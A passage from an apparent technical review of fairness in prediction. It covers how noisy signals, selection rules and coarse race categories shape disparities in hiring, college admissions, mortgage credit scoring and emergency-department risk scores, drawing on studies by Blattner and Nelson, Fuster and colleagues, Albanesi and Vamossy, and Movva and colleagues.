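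They distinguished this kind of group discrimination from unequal treatment of individuals within a group, which they considered inevitable because an imperfect test can give two equally skilled workers different scores and therefore different pay. Their argument holds for group averages, but an able member of B who is underpaid doesn't benefit when a less able member is overpaid.

The cancellation also depends on how employers behave. Some may dislike uncertainty and pay less for a worker whose skill is hard to judge. Once an employer has seen a score, the remaining variance in skill is the true variance times (1 − γ), which is 22.5 in A and 112.5 in B. Aigner and Cain's risk-averse employer subtracts a multiple of this variance from pay. If the multiple were 0.1, average pay would be 97.75 in A and 88.75 in B, although the groups are equally productive. Aigner and Cain did count this as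 economic discrimination, even though it comes from the test rather than from hostility.

Aigner and Cain doubted that employers' aversion to risk had a large effect on wages. Black workers earned perhaps 10–30% less than White workers with the same years of schooling, which seemed too much to attribute to risk. Large firms can absorb the risk of a few bad hires, and the employers who mind risk least should bid up the wages of undervalued workers. A large wage penalty would also make it profitable to develop better tests for these workers. They concluded that statistical theories probably did not explain most labour-market discrimination.

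The cancellation also fails when employers don't hire low scorers, because the group with noisier scores then loses its advantage among low scorers. In an extreme example, Aigner and Cain supposed that a test measured White workers' skill perfectly and Black workers' skill not at all, and that employers hired only people whose expected skill was above average. Those employers would hire half of the White workers and none of the Black workers. Aigner and Cain thought this model fitted college admissions better than the labour market.

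Noise can also create a difference in averages where none existed. Fang and Moro describe a model by Lundberg and Startz in which workers decide how much to invest in their skills before they apply for jobs. An employer who gives a score half weight passes on only half the value of any improvement, so workers invest in proportion to the weight, γ. With weights of 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, members of B would invest only 56% as much as members of A, and their average skill would be lower.

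Wage data offer a test of the simple model. Deb and Renou (2022), in *Which Wage Distributions Are Consistent with Statistical Discrimination?*, proved that if two groups have the same average productivity, differences in information cannot make one group's wages lower at every point of the distribution. In American data for 2019, Black workers earned 91% as much as White workers at the tenth percentile of each group's wages, 76% at the median and 65% at the 95th percentile. They earned less at every percentile reported, so differences in information alone do not explain the gap. The explanation must also involve bias, a difference in average productivity, or something outside the model, such as aversion to risk.

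Deb and Renou also show that yes-or-no decisions provide much weaker evidence of bias. Researchers often send employers fictitious CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent group, and count the invitations to interview. If employers believe that two groups have the same average productivity but that one varies more, they may invite more of its members because more of them seem likely to exceed a high threshold. Bias could produce the same difference in invitations, so researchers cannot use the counts to tell which of the two caused it.

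### Selection that ignores the noise

Phelps's employer knows how reliable the test is for each group. Many decision-makers do not know this, or choose not to use group membership. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies selectors who simply take the highest scores. It calls the unrecognised difference in noise between groups "implicit variance". This difference may arise because one group performs less consistently on the test, or because the selector has less experience with that group or less data about it.

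They assumed that both groups have the same distribution of true quality. Who is under-represented then depends on the selection rate:

- If fewer than half of all candidates succeed, the accurately measured group has the lower rate, because noise gives the other group more very high scores.
- If more than half succeed, the noisier group has the lower rate, because noise also gives it more very low scores. In the example, a raw cut-off of 85 accepts 83% of A and 76% of B.
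- If exactly half succeed, the rates are equal.

Emelianov and colleagues then studied demographic parity, a quota that requires the selector to accept both groups at the same rate. They proved that it raises the average true quality of the people selected at every selection rate except one half, where it changes nothing. A weaker quota, such as the American "four-fifths rule", never lowers quality compared with having none. Under that rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's.

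To see why, suppose in the running example that A and B are equally large and a raw cut-off of 130 fills all the places, which go to 5.4% of applicants. The last person admitted from each group scored 130, but the one from A has an expected quality of 127 and the one from B only 115. Replacing a borderline member of B with a borderline member of A therefore raises the expected quality of those admitted. The table compares three ways of filling the same number of places.

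| | Raw cut-off for A | Raw cut-off for B | Selected from A | Selected from B | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 130 | 130 | 2.9% | 7.9% | 123.2 |
| Equal rates | 125.4 | 134.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 125.2 |
| Highest shrunken estimates | 122.4 | 140.2 | 7.9% | 2.9% | 125.9 |

The quota achieves about three quarters of the improvement that a fully informed selector could, without anyone needing to know how noisy the measurements are. But it helps A, the accurately measured group. If the noisier group is a minority and places are scarce, the quota reduces the number of minority members selected. Emelianov and colleagues acknowledged that this seems counter-intuitive.

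The proof also assumes that the scores are unbiased. Simulations with other distributions of quality gave similar results, although the quota sometimes lowered average quality slightly. With a Pareto distribution, in which a few people have very high quality, the quota raised the average by up to 40% and never lowered it by more than 0.1%.

Emelianov and colleagues tested what happens when the groups' true distributions differ, using the grades of 384,977 candidates in India's 2009 engineering entrance exam. They treated the grades as true quality and added artificial noise. The men's grades had a higher mean than the women's (30.8 compared with 21.2) and a larger SD (51.8 compared with 39.3). When the added noise was much greater for women, equal selection rates could raise the average grade of those selected by 20% or more. When the noise was similar for both sexes and there were few places,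 equal rates lowered the average by about 2%, because more men had very high grades. Because the noise was artificial, the experiment does not show that quotas would improve admissions in India.

Many employers first draw up a shortlist and then assess the people on it more carefully. Emelianov and colleagues modelled this process by assuming that the second stage reveals each shortlisted candidate's true quality. A quota on the shortlist improved the final selection if the shortlist was only slightly longer than the number of places, or if it included more than half of the candidates. For shortlist lengths in between, the quota could reduce quality, though by no more than 2% in their experiments. A long shortlist that selected from each group at an equal rate could also make the final selection less equal than a shortlist with no quota.

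### Selection that takes the noise into account

Emelianov and colleagues (2021) compare these selectors with ones who know the noise in each group and rank people by shrunken estimates. When places are scarce and true quality has the same distribution in both groups, the informed selectors make the opposite error and choose too few members of the noisier group. A quota then helps that group but lowers the average quality of those selected, because the shrunken estimates already made the best use of the information. In the running example, the average falls only from 125.9 to 125.2. They also prove a general upper limit on this loss.

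The effect of a quota therefore depends on how the selector works. Emelianov and colleagues suggest that policymakers find this out first, which should be fairly easy because only the informed selector uses group membership. They consider the informed selector the more relevant model when employers find a group hard to assess because they have hired few of its members before.

A selector's knowledge of the noise also matters when groups differ in true spread. Groups B and C have identical scores, so a selector who uses raw scores accepts 7.9% of each at a cut-off of 130. An informed selector would accept 6.7% of C but only 0.2% of B. With the informed selector, a high variance of scores is an advantage only if it comes from real differences in quality.

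All of these calculations assume that candidates don't respond to the selection rule. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) extends the approach to candidates who respond to the rule to improve their chances, so changing the rule can also change the quality of the applicants.

### Adding or dropping a test

Garg and colleagues used the same reasoning to study whether universities should require standardised tests. A university that knows more about applicants from familiar schools may learn little from their test scores but a great deal from the scores of other applicants.

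Suppose the original scores in the running example come from school records, and the university adds a test with a noise SD of 15 in both groups. If the two signals are independent, their precisions add, where precision is one divided by the noise variance. The overall weight on the evidence rises only from 0.90 to 0.91 in A, but from 0.50 to 0.67 in B. The share of B with a shrunken estimate of at least 130 rises from 0.2% to 0.7%, while A's share remains about 1.8%.

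A required test also excludes people who do not take it. Garg and colleagues cite research that found that for every ten poor American students who score as college-ready on the SAT or ACT, another five would score that well but take neither exam. They proved that dropping the test makes the student body more diverse only if the disadvantaged group's access to it is below some threshold. In the example, if the cut-off stays at 130, more members of B pass with the test than without it as long as at least about a third of them can take it. That threshold depends on the level of noise.

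If everyone has access to the test, dropping it always lowers the average ability of the students admitted from both groups, because the university has less information. Dropping it may still increase diversity if the test was much more informative about the advantaged group than about the other. But the most able students in both groups then have a lower chance of admission, and the gap in that chance between equally able students from different groups widens among these students.

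Garg and colleagues also ran simulations based on student records from the University of Texas at Austin. Dropping the test improved every measure of merit and fairness in some settings and worsened every measure in others. The results depended partly on which students chose to take the test. Their model has two universities, and only the preferred one requires a test. Some middling students skip it because they expect a place at the other university, while some weaker students take it because the preferred university is their only remaining chance.

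## Thin and noisy records: evidence from mortgage lending

A credit score is a noisy signal of whether someone will repay a loan. If the score is noisier for one group, a lender who allows for the noise will tend to reject more borrowers from that group who would have repaid. In *How Costly is Noise*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) looked for this effect in the credit records of 50 million US consumers.

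### How well the scores predict default

The records covered 2009 to 2017 and came from TransUnion, a credit bureau (a company that collects data on people's loans). Blattner and Nelson linked them to marketing data, property deeds and information about lenders. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and put all racial and ethnic minorities in one category. They counted the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income.

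A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Studying only approved applicants could be misleading, because lenders do not approve people at random. Blattner and Nelson therefore used applicants' other debts, counting an applicant as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years.

They could check this measure on approved applicants, whose mortgage payments they could see. Of those who fell this far behind on other debts, 42% also fell behind on their mortgage, compared with about 4% of everyone else. But the measure is an imperfect substitute, because it missed 65% of the people who fell behind on a mortgage.

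Blattner and Nelson measured accuracy mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

They tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score. Its AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants, 7% below the 0.863 for others. This means the score ranked a defaulter and a non-defaulter in the wrong order about 20% of the time among minority applicants and 14% of the time among others. For low-income applicants, the AUC was 0.787, 9% below the 0.868 for those with higher incomes. The racial gap in AUC was smaller, at 0.025, in a check that used borrowers' self-reported race but included only approved mortgages.

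The AUC measures only how well a score ranks applicants, so if a score overstated every minority applicant's risk by the same amount, its AUC within that group would not change. Earlier studies had found that people with the same credit score default at different rates in different groups, which many researchers read as a sign of bias. In simulations, Blattner and Nelson showed that noise alone can produce this pattern when the groups differ in their true risk. When scores are noisy, the default rate among people with the same score is pulled towards their own group's average, an effect called shrinkage.

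### Modelling bias and data bias

Blattner and Nelson distinguish two reasons why a credit score may be less accurate for one group. Modelling bias means that the model misses a difference between groups in how the features relate to default. For example, US law forbids lenders to use race in credit scoring, which could prevent a model from applying a rule that fits minority borrowers better. Data bias means that one group's records contain less information, such as "thin files" with few past loans. A developer can reduce modelling bias by training the model differently, but this doesn't supply the information missing from the records.

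A June 2021 revision used three terms instead. Approximation error corresponds to modelling bias, data error comes from the records, and irreducible error is the unpredictability that would remain even with ideal records. Chen and colleagues, who divide error into bias, variance and noise, would count most of the data error and irreducible error as noise.

If modelling bias were the main problem, giving each group its own model should narrow the gap. Blattner and Nelson tested this on 364,979 mortgage applicants, 23% of whom belonged to a minority. They used 219 features from the credit records and several kinds of model, including XGBoost, which builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They also tried reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally in training.

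| | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| XGBoost, one model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost, separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost, groups reweighted | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Neither change made much difference. The results for low-income applicants were similar, with a gap of 0.077 for the pooled model, 0.074 for separate models and 0.076 after reweighting.

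This counts against a simple reading of the argument about majorities. Non-minority applicants supplied 77% of the training data, but the pooled model worked about as well for minority applicants as a model built only for them. Blattner and Nelson doubt that the flexible models achieved this by inferring each applicant's group, because a simpler logistic regression with 35 features was worse at identifying minority applicants and also gained almost nothing from separate models. They conclude that the features have a similar relationship to default in both groups. The separate models also relied on similar features in similar ways.

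The records themselves explained more. The commercial score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score was also less accurate for people who had defaulted before and for people who had never had a mortgage. Both groups were more common among minority applicants.

To measure how much these differences mattered, Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of credit file and split the gap in accuracy into two parts:

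gap = Σ (difference in shares × average AUC) + Σ (difference in AUC × average share)

Each sum runs over the nine types. The first sum gives the part of the gap that arises because minority applicants more often have the less informative types of file. For example, 24% of them had a thin file with a serious past default, compared with 11% of other applicants, and the score was least accurate for this type. This part made up 46% of the gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants. The calculation is approximate because a group's AUC is not exactly an average of the AUCs of the types within it.

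The other half of the gap remained between people with the same type of file and was largest among those with no past default. Among people with thin files, the score's AUC was 0.075 lower for minority applicants if they had never defaulted and 0.023 lower if they had defaulted seriously. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit bureaus often lack, did not narrow the gap.

Blattner and Nelson suggest that the remainder may be impossible to reduce. Earlier research found that recessions affect the earnings of minority and low-income workers more, so a good payment record may predict their future payments less well. Blattner and Nelson's evidence for this is only suggestive, and they could not rule out that other data, such as bank transactions, would help.

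### What equally precise scores would change

To estimate the effect of the noise, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a lender who sees two signals about each applicant. One is the credit score, and the other combines everything else the lender knows, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. The lender shrinks these signals towards the group's average and approves applicants whose estimates pass a cut-off.

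Nobody can observe the noise in a lender's information directly, so Blattner and Nelson inferred it partly from how often marginal borrowers, whom lenders only just approve, default. These borrowers would default as often as other approved borrowers if the lender's information were worthless, and much more often if it were very informative.

They identified marginal borrowers using the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law under which regulators examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas. Banks increase their lending in these areas shortly before an examination, and the extra borrowers are mostly people they would otherwise have turned down. Among minority borrowers, 6.9% of marginal borrowers defaulted, compared with 5.5% of all approved borrowers. For other borrowers, the figures were 6.3% and 4.2%. The difference is smaller for minority borrowers, as expected if lenders know less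 about them. But the marginal default rates are uncertain, with standard errors of 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points, and the model also uses other evidence, such as how steeply default rates fall as scores rise.

Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others. The noise is small compared with the true differences in risk between applicants, so this gap matters less than it may seem. Under their estimated variances, a lender who had only the credit score would give it a weight of 0.98 for non-minority applicants and 0.87 for minority applicants.

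They then simulated what would happen if scores were as precise for the disadvantaged groups as for everyone else.

| Approval rate | Current scores | Equally precise scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-minority applicants | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Minority applicants | 37.4% | 45.4% |
| Higher-income applicants | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Low-income applicants | 35.7% | 36.5% |

With more precise scores, the racial gap in approvals fell from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points. Almost half of the increase in minority approvals came from fewer mistaken rejections, where a lender with perfect knowledge of the applicant's risk would have approved the loan. The income gap barely changed, falling from 17.8 to 17.0 points. For low-income applicants, mistaken approvals fell from 9.9% to 5.5%, but mistaken rejections rose from 6.2% to 8.6%.

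A second simulation removed all the lender's information except the credit score. The rate of mistaken rejections rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants, but only from 3.2% to 3.9% for others. Lenders who automate decisions by relying more heavily on scores could therefore reject more good minority borrowers.

These results depend on simulations that keep each group's true risk the same, assume that competition leaves lenders with no profit, and assume that a lender loses 40% of a loan when a borrower defaults. They also assume that the lender knows how noisy the scores are for each group, although the law restricts the use of race. The default rates come from refinancing loans in low- and moderate-income areas, so they may not apply to people buying a first home.

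The simulation also assumes equal precision without providing a way to achieve it. If part of the difference in accuracy is irreducible, no improvement in the records would make the scores equally precise. Even the part that comes from thin files may be hard to remove, because people who can't get credit have fewer chances to build a record. Blattner and Nelson use the term "credit score hysteresis" for the possibility that unequal access to credit leads to unequal records later.

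### Who gains from a more accurate model

A more accurate model can benefit some groups more than others even if it predicts better for all of them. *Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) studied this with US mortgages.

Suppose an old model gives 100 borrowers the same 4% risk of default. A better model finds that 50 of them have a 2% risk and the other 50 have a 6% risk. The average is still 4%, but half of the borrowers now look safer and half look riskier. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread. It occurs whenever a lender moves to a more flexible type of model that can also represent every rule the old type could, provided that each model minimises squared error. For such models,

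variance of outcomes = variance of predictions + mean squared error

The variance of outcomes depends on who actually defaults, so it is the same for every model. A model with a smaller error must therefore make more varied predictions, so some borrowers gain and others lose.

The losers may be concentrated in one group. Suppose the true risk of default, in per cent, is 2 + x², where x is some measure of debt. This curve is convex: it gets steeper as x rises. Two groups of equal size each have an average x of 3. In the narrow group, half the members have an x of 2 and half have 4. In the wide group, half have an x of 1 and half have 5. The table compares a straight line fitted to everyone with a flexible model that learns the true curve.

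| | x | Risk from straight line | Risk from flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide group, lower half | 1 | 1.5% | 3% |
| Narrow group, lower half | 2 | 7.5% | 6% |
| Narrow group, upper half | 4 | 19.5% | 18% |
| Wide group, upper half | 5 | 25.5% | 27% |

The straight line gives both groups an average risk of 13.5%, while the flexible model gives the narrow group 12% and the wide group 15%. The average of x² is the square of the mean plus the variance, so the group with the larger variance has the higher average risk. Everyone in the wide group is worse off under the flexible model, although it does not use group membership.

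This differs from the effect of signal noise because the spread here is real. The flexible model's predictions are correct, and the straight line underestimated the wide group's risk. If the curve bent the other way, the wide group would gain.

Fuster and colleagues also describe a second mechanism, which they call triangulation. Suppose risk rises linearly with x but is higher for one group at every value of x. If the group has the same average x as everyone else, a linear model can't detect its members. But if they more often have extreme values of x, a flexible model can use those values as a sign of membership and raise its risk estimate for everyone who has them, including people outside the group.

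### Simulated interest rates

Fuster and colleagues used records of 9.4 million mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013, and defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on payments within three years. They compared logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, with a random forest. In figures they presented in September 2020, the random forest had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.857 for logistic regression.

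Most of this improvement came from flexibility rather than triangulation. Adding borrowers' race to the logistic regression produced about 6% of the total gain in AUC, and switching to a random forest produced the other 94%. This agrees with Blattner and Nelson's finding that information about group membership adds little to a credit model.

The researchers then simulated competing lenders who set interest rates using each model.

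| | Approved, logistic regression | Approved, random forest | SD of interest rates, logistic regression | SD of interest rates, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | 0.274 | 0.322 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | 0.296 | 0.356 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | 0.333 | 0.414 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.365 | 0.461 |

The interest rates are in percentage points relative to the market average at the time. The random forest increased approvals in every group, and most among Black borrowers. It also made interest rates vary more within every group. Their standard deviation rose about 1.35 times as much for White Hispanic borrowers as for White non-Hispanic borrowers, and 1.6 times as much for Black borrowers. Among people whom lenders would approve with either model, the standard deviation rose by 0.06 for Black and Hispanic borrowers together and by 0.03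 for White and Asian borrowers.

The gap in average interest rates also widened slightly. Black borrowers' average rate rose from 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points above the market average, while White non-Hispanic borrowers' rate went from 0.08 to 0.09 below it. Part of the increase came from newly approved borrowers, who would pay about one percentage point above the market average. Fuster and colleagues concluded in an article for VoxEU that machine learning affected loan prices unequally but helped disadvantaged groups get loans.

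More varied interest rates do not harm everyone in a group. Under the random forest, the riskiest Black borrowers would pay more, but the safest would pay less, because the logistic regression had understated how much they differed from other Black borrowers with similar records.

The simulation is also limited by its data, which include only people who received a mortgage and so contain no outcomes for rejected applicants. Lenders had also charged riskier borrowers higher rates, which makes it hard to tell how far a high rate itself causes default. Fuster and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using only fully documented loans backed by government-sponsored companies and scaling down the apparent effect of interest rates on default.

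### A machine-learning score that narrowed the gap

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Credit Scores*. They used records from Experian, another credit bureau, for a nationally representative panel of a million households. Their model averages the predictions of a neural network and a set of decision trees. It uses 79 features from credit reports and no information on age, income or location. They compared the model with a widely used conventional credit score.

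The conventional score and the new model both aimed to predict whether someone would fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years. By the new model's estimates of default risk, the conventional score put 41% of consumers in the wrong risk category. The new model was more accurate for every group and improved most for the groups that the conventional score served worst.

| | AUC, conventional score | AUC, machine-learning model |
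|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Non-minority | 0.864 | 0.910 |
| Lowest fifth of incomes | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Higher incomes | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 |
| 30 and over | 0.865 | 0.913 |

The racial gap in accuracy fell from 0.062 to 0.029, and the income gap fell from 0.132 to 0.053. *One threshold doesn't fit all* similarly reports that machine learning identified creditworthy people better in all groups but remained more accurate for the majority.

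Albanesi and Vamossy attribute the improvement to better predictions from poor records. Among minority consumers with thin files, the AUC was 0.77 with the conventional score and 0.87 with the new model. They also calculated that if minority consumers had the same mix of long and short credit histories as other consumers, the conventional score's AUC for them would rise by 0.019, but the new model's by only 0.004.

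The new model also moved some groups up the rankings relative to everyone else: minority consumers by about one percentile on average, people under 30 by two, and people with low incomes by four or five. The new model depends less on the length of a person's credit history, which accounts for 8% of the variation in its rankings and a reported 15% in conventional scores. This helps people who have not had time to build a long record.

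### Why the studies disagree

The two studies made different main comparisons, although Albanesi and Vamossy present their results as contrary to Blattner and Nelson's. Albanesi and Vamossy compared machine learning with a commercial score. Blattner and Nelson's test of modelling bias compared machine-learning models with one another, to see whether separate training or reweighting helped. Blattner and Nelson's pooled XGBoost model also beat the commercial score, raising the AUC by 0.066 for minority applicants and 0.058 for others. Both studies found that machine learning helped minorities slightly more than other applicants, but it narrowed the racial gap much further in Albanesi and Vamossy's data.

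Albanesi and Vamossy found that the main groups of features had almost the same importance in predictions for minority and non-minority consumers. Like Blattner and Nelson, they also concluded that the relationship between features and default is similar across groups, which is the point that matters most for the argument about pooling.

The difference in size may come partly from who was in the data. Blattner and Nelson studied people applying for mortgages, while Albanesi and Vamossy's panel covered consumers in general, including those already behind on their debts. Of the consumers in default in one quarter, 85% were still in default in the next. Among minority consumers, the new model raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.85 for those with a delinquency on their record, but only from 0.74 to 0.81 for those who were up to date on all their accounts. Some of the overall gain may therefore come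 from predicting which people in difficulty will remain in difficulty, which is less useful to a lender considering new mortgage applicants.

The choice of sample may also explain much of the disagreement with Fuster and colleagues, who studied only people with mortgages. When Albanesi and Vamossy analyzed only consumers they could match to mortgage records, their model ranked minority borrowers about one percentile lower, relative to other borrowers, than the conventional score did. Young and low-income borrowers still gained. Albanesi and Vamossy suggest that having a mortgage raises a conventional score by adding variety to a person's credit record, while their model gives this variety less weight.

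The studies also measured different outcomes. Because the AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, a group's AUC and its average predicted risk can both rise. Machine learning could therefore make predictions more accurate for Black borrowers, as Albanesi and Vamossy's results suggest, and also raise their average interest rate, as in Fuster and colleagues' simulation.

The studies also defined race differently. In their national panel, Albanesi and Vamossy counted people as minority consumers if they lived in a zip code where more than half of residents were Black or Hispanic. This misclassifies Black and Hispanic people who live elsewhere and White people who live in those zip codes. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* (2025) found larger racial gaps in credit scores than studies that relied on zip codes, and much larger gaps than studies of mortgage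 data. Studies that use zip codes or mortgage data may therefore understate the differences between groups.

The same work reports median credit scores of 768 for Asian, 743 for White, 671 for Hispanic and 604 for Black individuals. Blattner and Nelson's minority category combined Asian applicants with Black and Hispanic ones, although the Asian median is 25 points above the White median and the Black median is 139 points below it. Their separate model for minorities was therefore also a pooled model. It did not improve accuracy, which is good evidence that minority applicants as a whole do not need a different rule, but weaker evidence about any one group in that category.

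## Broad racial categories: evidence from clinical prediction

A category as broad as Blattner and Nelson's "minority" can hide differences between the groups inside it. Many American hospital records, for example, list both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian", although diabetes is nearly twice as common among the Indian patients. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such labels also hide differences in how well medical risk scores work. It calls broad labels such as "Hispanic" coarse, and the narrower labels inside them, such as "Guatemalan", granular.

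### The Boston emergency department study

The study covered 418,000 visits by 201,000 adults to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients there can describe themselves with a coarse category or with a granular one, such as "Asian - Chinese". The researchers divided four coarse groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino and White) into 26 granular groups. Four of the 26 consist of patients who gave only a coarse category.

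The researchers studied three outcomes:

- hospitalisation, which followed about 45% of visits
- a critical outcome, meaning death in hospital or a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (about 6%)
- a return to the emergency department within 72 hours of discharge (about 3%)

They tested five risk scores. Two were existing simple formulas based on vital signs and age, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and the Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage (CART) score. The other three were logistic regressions, one for each outcome, which they trained on the hospital's records. The regressions used 64 features, such as age, sex, blood pressure, past illnesses and the patient's main complaint, but did not use race.

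The researchers measured performance by the false positive rate, the false negative rate, the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The AUPRC is high if a score can find most of the patients who have the outcome without flagging many who don't. It also depends on how common the outcome is, so random scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.45 for hospitalisation and about 0.03 for return visits.

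Chance alone will make performance vary between small groups. The researchers therefore trained and tested the regressions on 1,000 random divisions of the data. They also multiplied each p-value (the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large) by 312, the number of comparisons. The table shows how many of the four coarse groups contained at least one granular group whose results differed significantly from those of the whole coarse group.

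| | AUPRC | AUC | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisation | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Critical outcome | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Return visit | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Of the 48 comparisons, 34 showed a difference. For example, the hospitalisation model had a lower AUPRC for Colombian, Mexican and South American patients than for Hispanic patients overall, and a higher one for Salvadoran patients. The AUC varied least, with significant differences in only half of the AUC comparisons.

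Movva and colleagues then compared the variation within coarse groups with the variation between them. For each measure, they calculated the standard deviation across the four coarse groups and the average standard deviation across the granular groups inside each one. Variation within coarse groups was larger for 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, and sometimes more than twice as large. A hospital that compared only Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients would miss the variation within each group.

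The calculation weights each granular group in a coarse group equally, so 774 visits by Korean patients count as much as 7,271 visits by Chinese patients. It measures how much the groups differ, rather than how many patients the differences affect.

The results did not depend much on the type of model. When the researchers replaced the regressions with XGBoost, the more flexible method that Blattner and Nelson also used, overall accuracy hardly changed and the model tended to do badly on the same granular groups, though fewer comparisons were significant (28 of 48). The order of the groups was also similar for NEWS, which the researchers did not train on the hospital's records. For hospitalisation, the rank correlation between NEWS's AUPRCs and the regression's across the granular groups was 0.93. The gaps therefore can't come only from which patients were in the training data.

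### Why the model missed more Brazilian patients

Movva and colleagues followed Census guidelines and counted Brazilian Americans as non-Hispanic White, which some researchers dispute. All three regressions had a significantly lower AUPRC for the 820 Brazilian patients than for White patients overall. The hospital admitted Brazilian patients less often. According to Movva and colleagues, the model consequently underestimated Brazilian patients' risk, which led to more false negatives and fewer false positives.

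The model's estimate depends on each patient's features, so if Brazilian patients more often have features that usually go with low risk, more of them will get low scores, including some who turn out to need a hospital bed. This may seem backwards, because a model that treated Brazilian patients as average White patients would overestimate their risk.

A group can have more missed cases for this reason even when every score is correct. Suppose each patient has either a 30% or a 70% risk of hospitalisation, and the model flags everyone with a 70% risk. The table gives invented figures for two groups of 200 patients.

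| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 70% risk | 100 | 50 |
| Patients with a 30% risk | 100 | 150 |
| Patients hospitalised | 100 | 80 |
| Of these, missed by the model | 30 | 45 |
| False negative rate | 30% | 56% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.5% |

The second group has a lower hospitalisation rate, a higher false negative rate and a lower false positive rate, the same pattern that Movva and colleagues found for Brazilian patients. The pattern therefore does not prove that the model's scores are wrong for Brazilian patients, although those whom the model misses may still be harmed.

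Calibration tests more directly whether scores are wrong. Across all patients, the predicted risk of hospitalisation differed from the actual rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points, and the error was below 0.3 points for the other two outcomes. But in 8 of the 12 combinations of coarse group and outcome, at least one granular group had a significantly different calibration error. These differences are weaker evidence than they seem, because calibration error tends to be higher in small groups, where actual rates differ more from predictions by chance.

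### Outcome rates, features and relationships

Movva and colleagues looked for three kinds of difference that could explain the gaps. The first was in how often each outcome occurred. Outcome rates differed significantly between granular groups and had rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.88 with the AUPRC, false positive rate and false negative rate. But they did not correlate with the AUC, which also varied within coarse groups, so outcome rates cannot fully explain the gaps.

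Granular groups within the same broad category also differed in their features. Hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid) was 2.9 times as common among Indian patients as among other Asian patients. One diagnosis of heart disease with heart failure was nine times as common among Russian patients as among other White patients. Black patients who described themselves as African, Caribbean or Cape Verdean had fewer long-term illnesses than those who gave only the category "Black". Movva and colleagues suggest that more of the first group may be immigrants, who tend to be healthier than people born in the United States.

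The third possibility was a difference in the feature-outcome relationship, P(Y|X), which is the kind of difference that makes a pooled rule wrong for some groups. To test for it, the researchers fitted two logistic regressions within each coarse group:

1. outcome ~ features + granular group
2. outcome ~ features + granular group + (features × granular group)

The first regression allows overall risk to differ between granular groups but gives each feature the same effect in all of them. The second adds interaction terms, which let each feature's effect vary by granular group. The second fitted significantly better, even after allowing for its extra terms, in 11 of the 12 combinations of coarse group and outcome. The exception was return visits by Asian patients.

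The researchers then tested 30 features one at a time. In predictions of the critical outcome, the effect varied significantly for two features among White patients, seven among Black patients, eight among Hispanic patients and nine among Asian patients. One of these features was the severity rating from 1 to 5 that nurses give each patient on arrival. If nurses rated patients consistently by their risk of deterioration, a given rating would imply the same risk in every group. But the rating's effect varied within the Asian, Black and White categories, which suggests that the ratings work better for some groups than others. Such a difference may come from how nurses measure severity rather than from biology.

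These results contrast with the evidence from lending, where features had a similar relationship to default in minority and non-minority groups, but the tests were different. Blattner and Nelson tested whether separate models predicted default more accurately, while Movva and colleagues tested whether the relationships differed at all. With hundreds of thousands of visits, a statistical test can detect differences too small to affect predictions much. Movva and colleagues did not test whether a model with the interaction terms would work better for the granular groups, and they left ways to reduce the gaps to later work.

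Adding a fixed amount to the score of everyone in a granular group would change who passes the threshold, but this simple correction would not improve the group's AUC or AUPRC.

### Group size, noise and missing labels

In the Boston data, the size of a granular group mostly did not predict how well the models performed on it, although having too few examples is a common explanation for poor performance in a minority. For hospitalisation and the critical outcome, none of the four measures correlated significantly with group size. For return visits, only the AUPRC and the false positive rate did. With 26 groups, such a test could miss a weak relationship. But the regressions also reached their full accuracy with only about 30% of the data, so more records of the same kind would probably not have helped. In Chen and colleagues' terms, variance does not seem to be the main source of these gaps.

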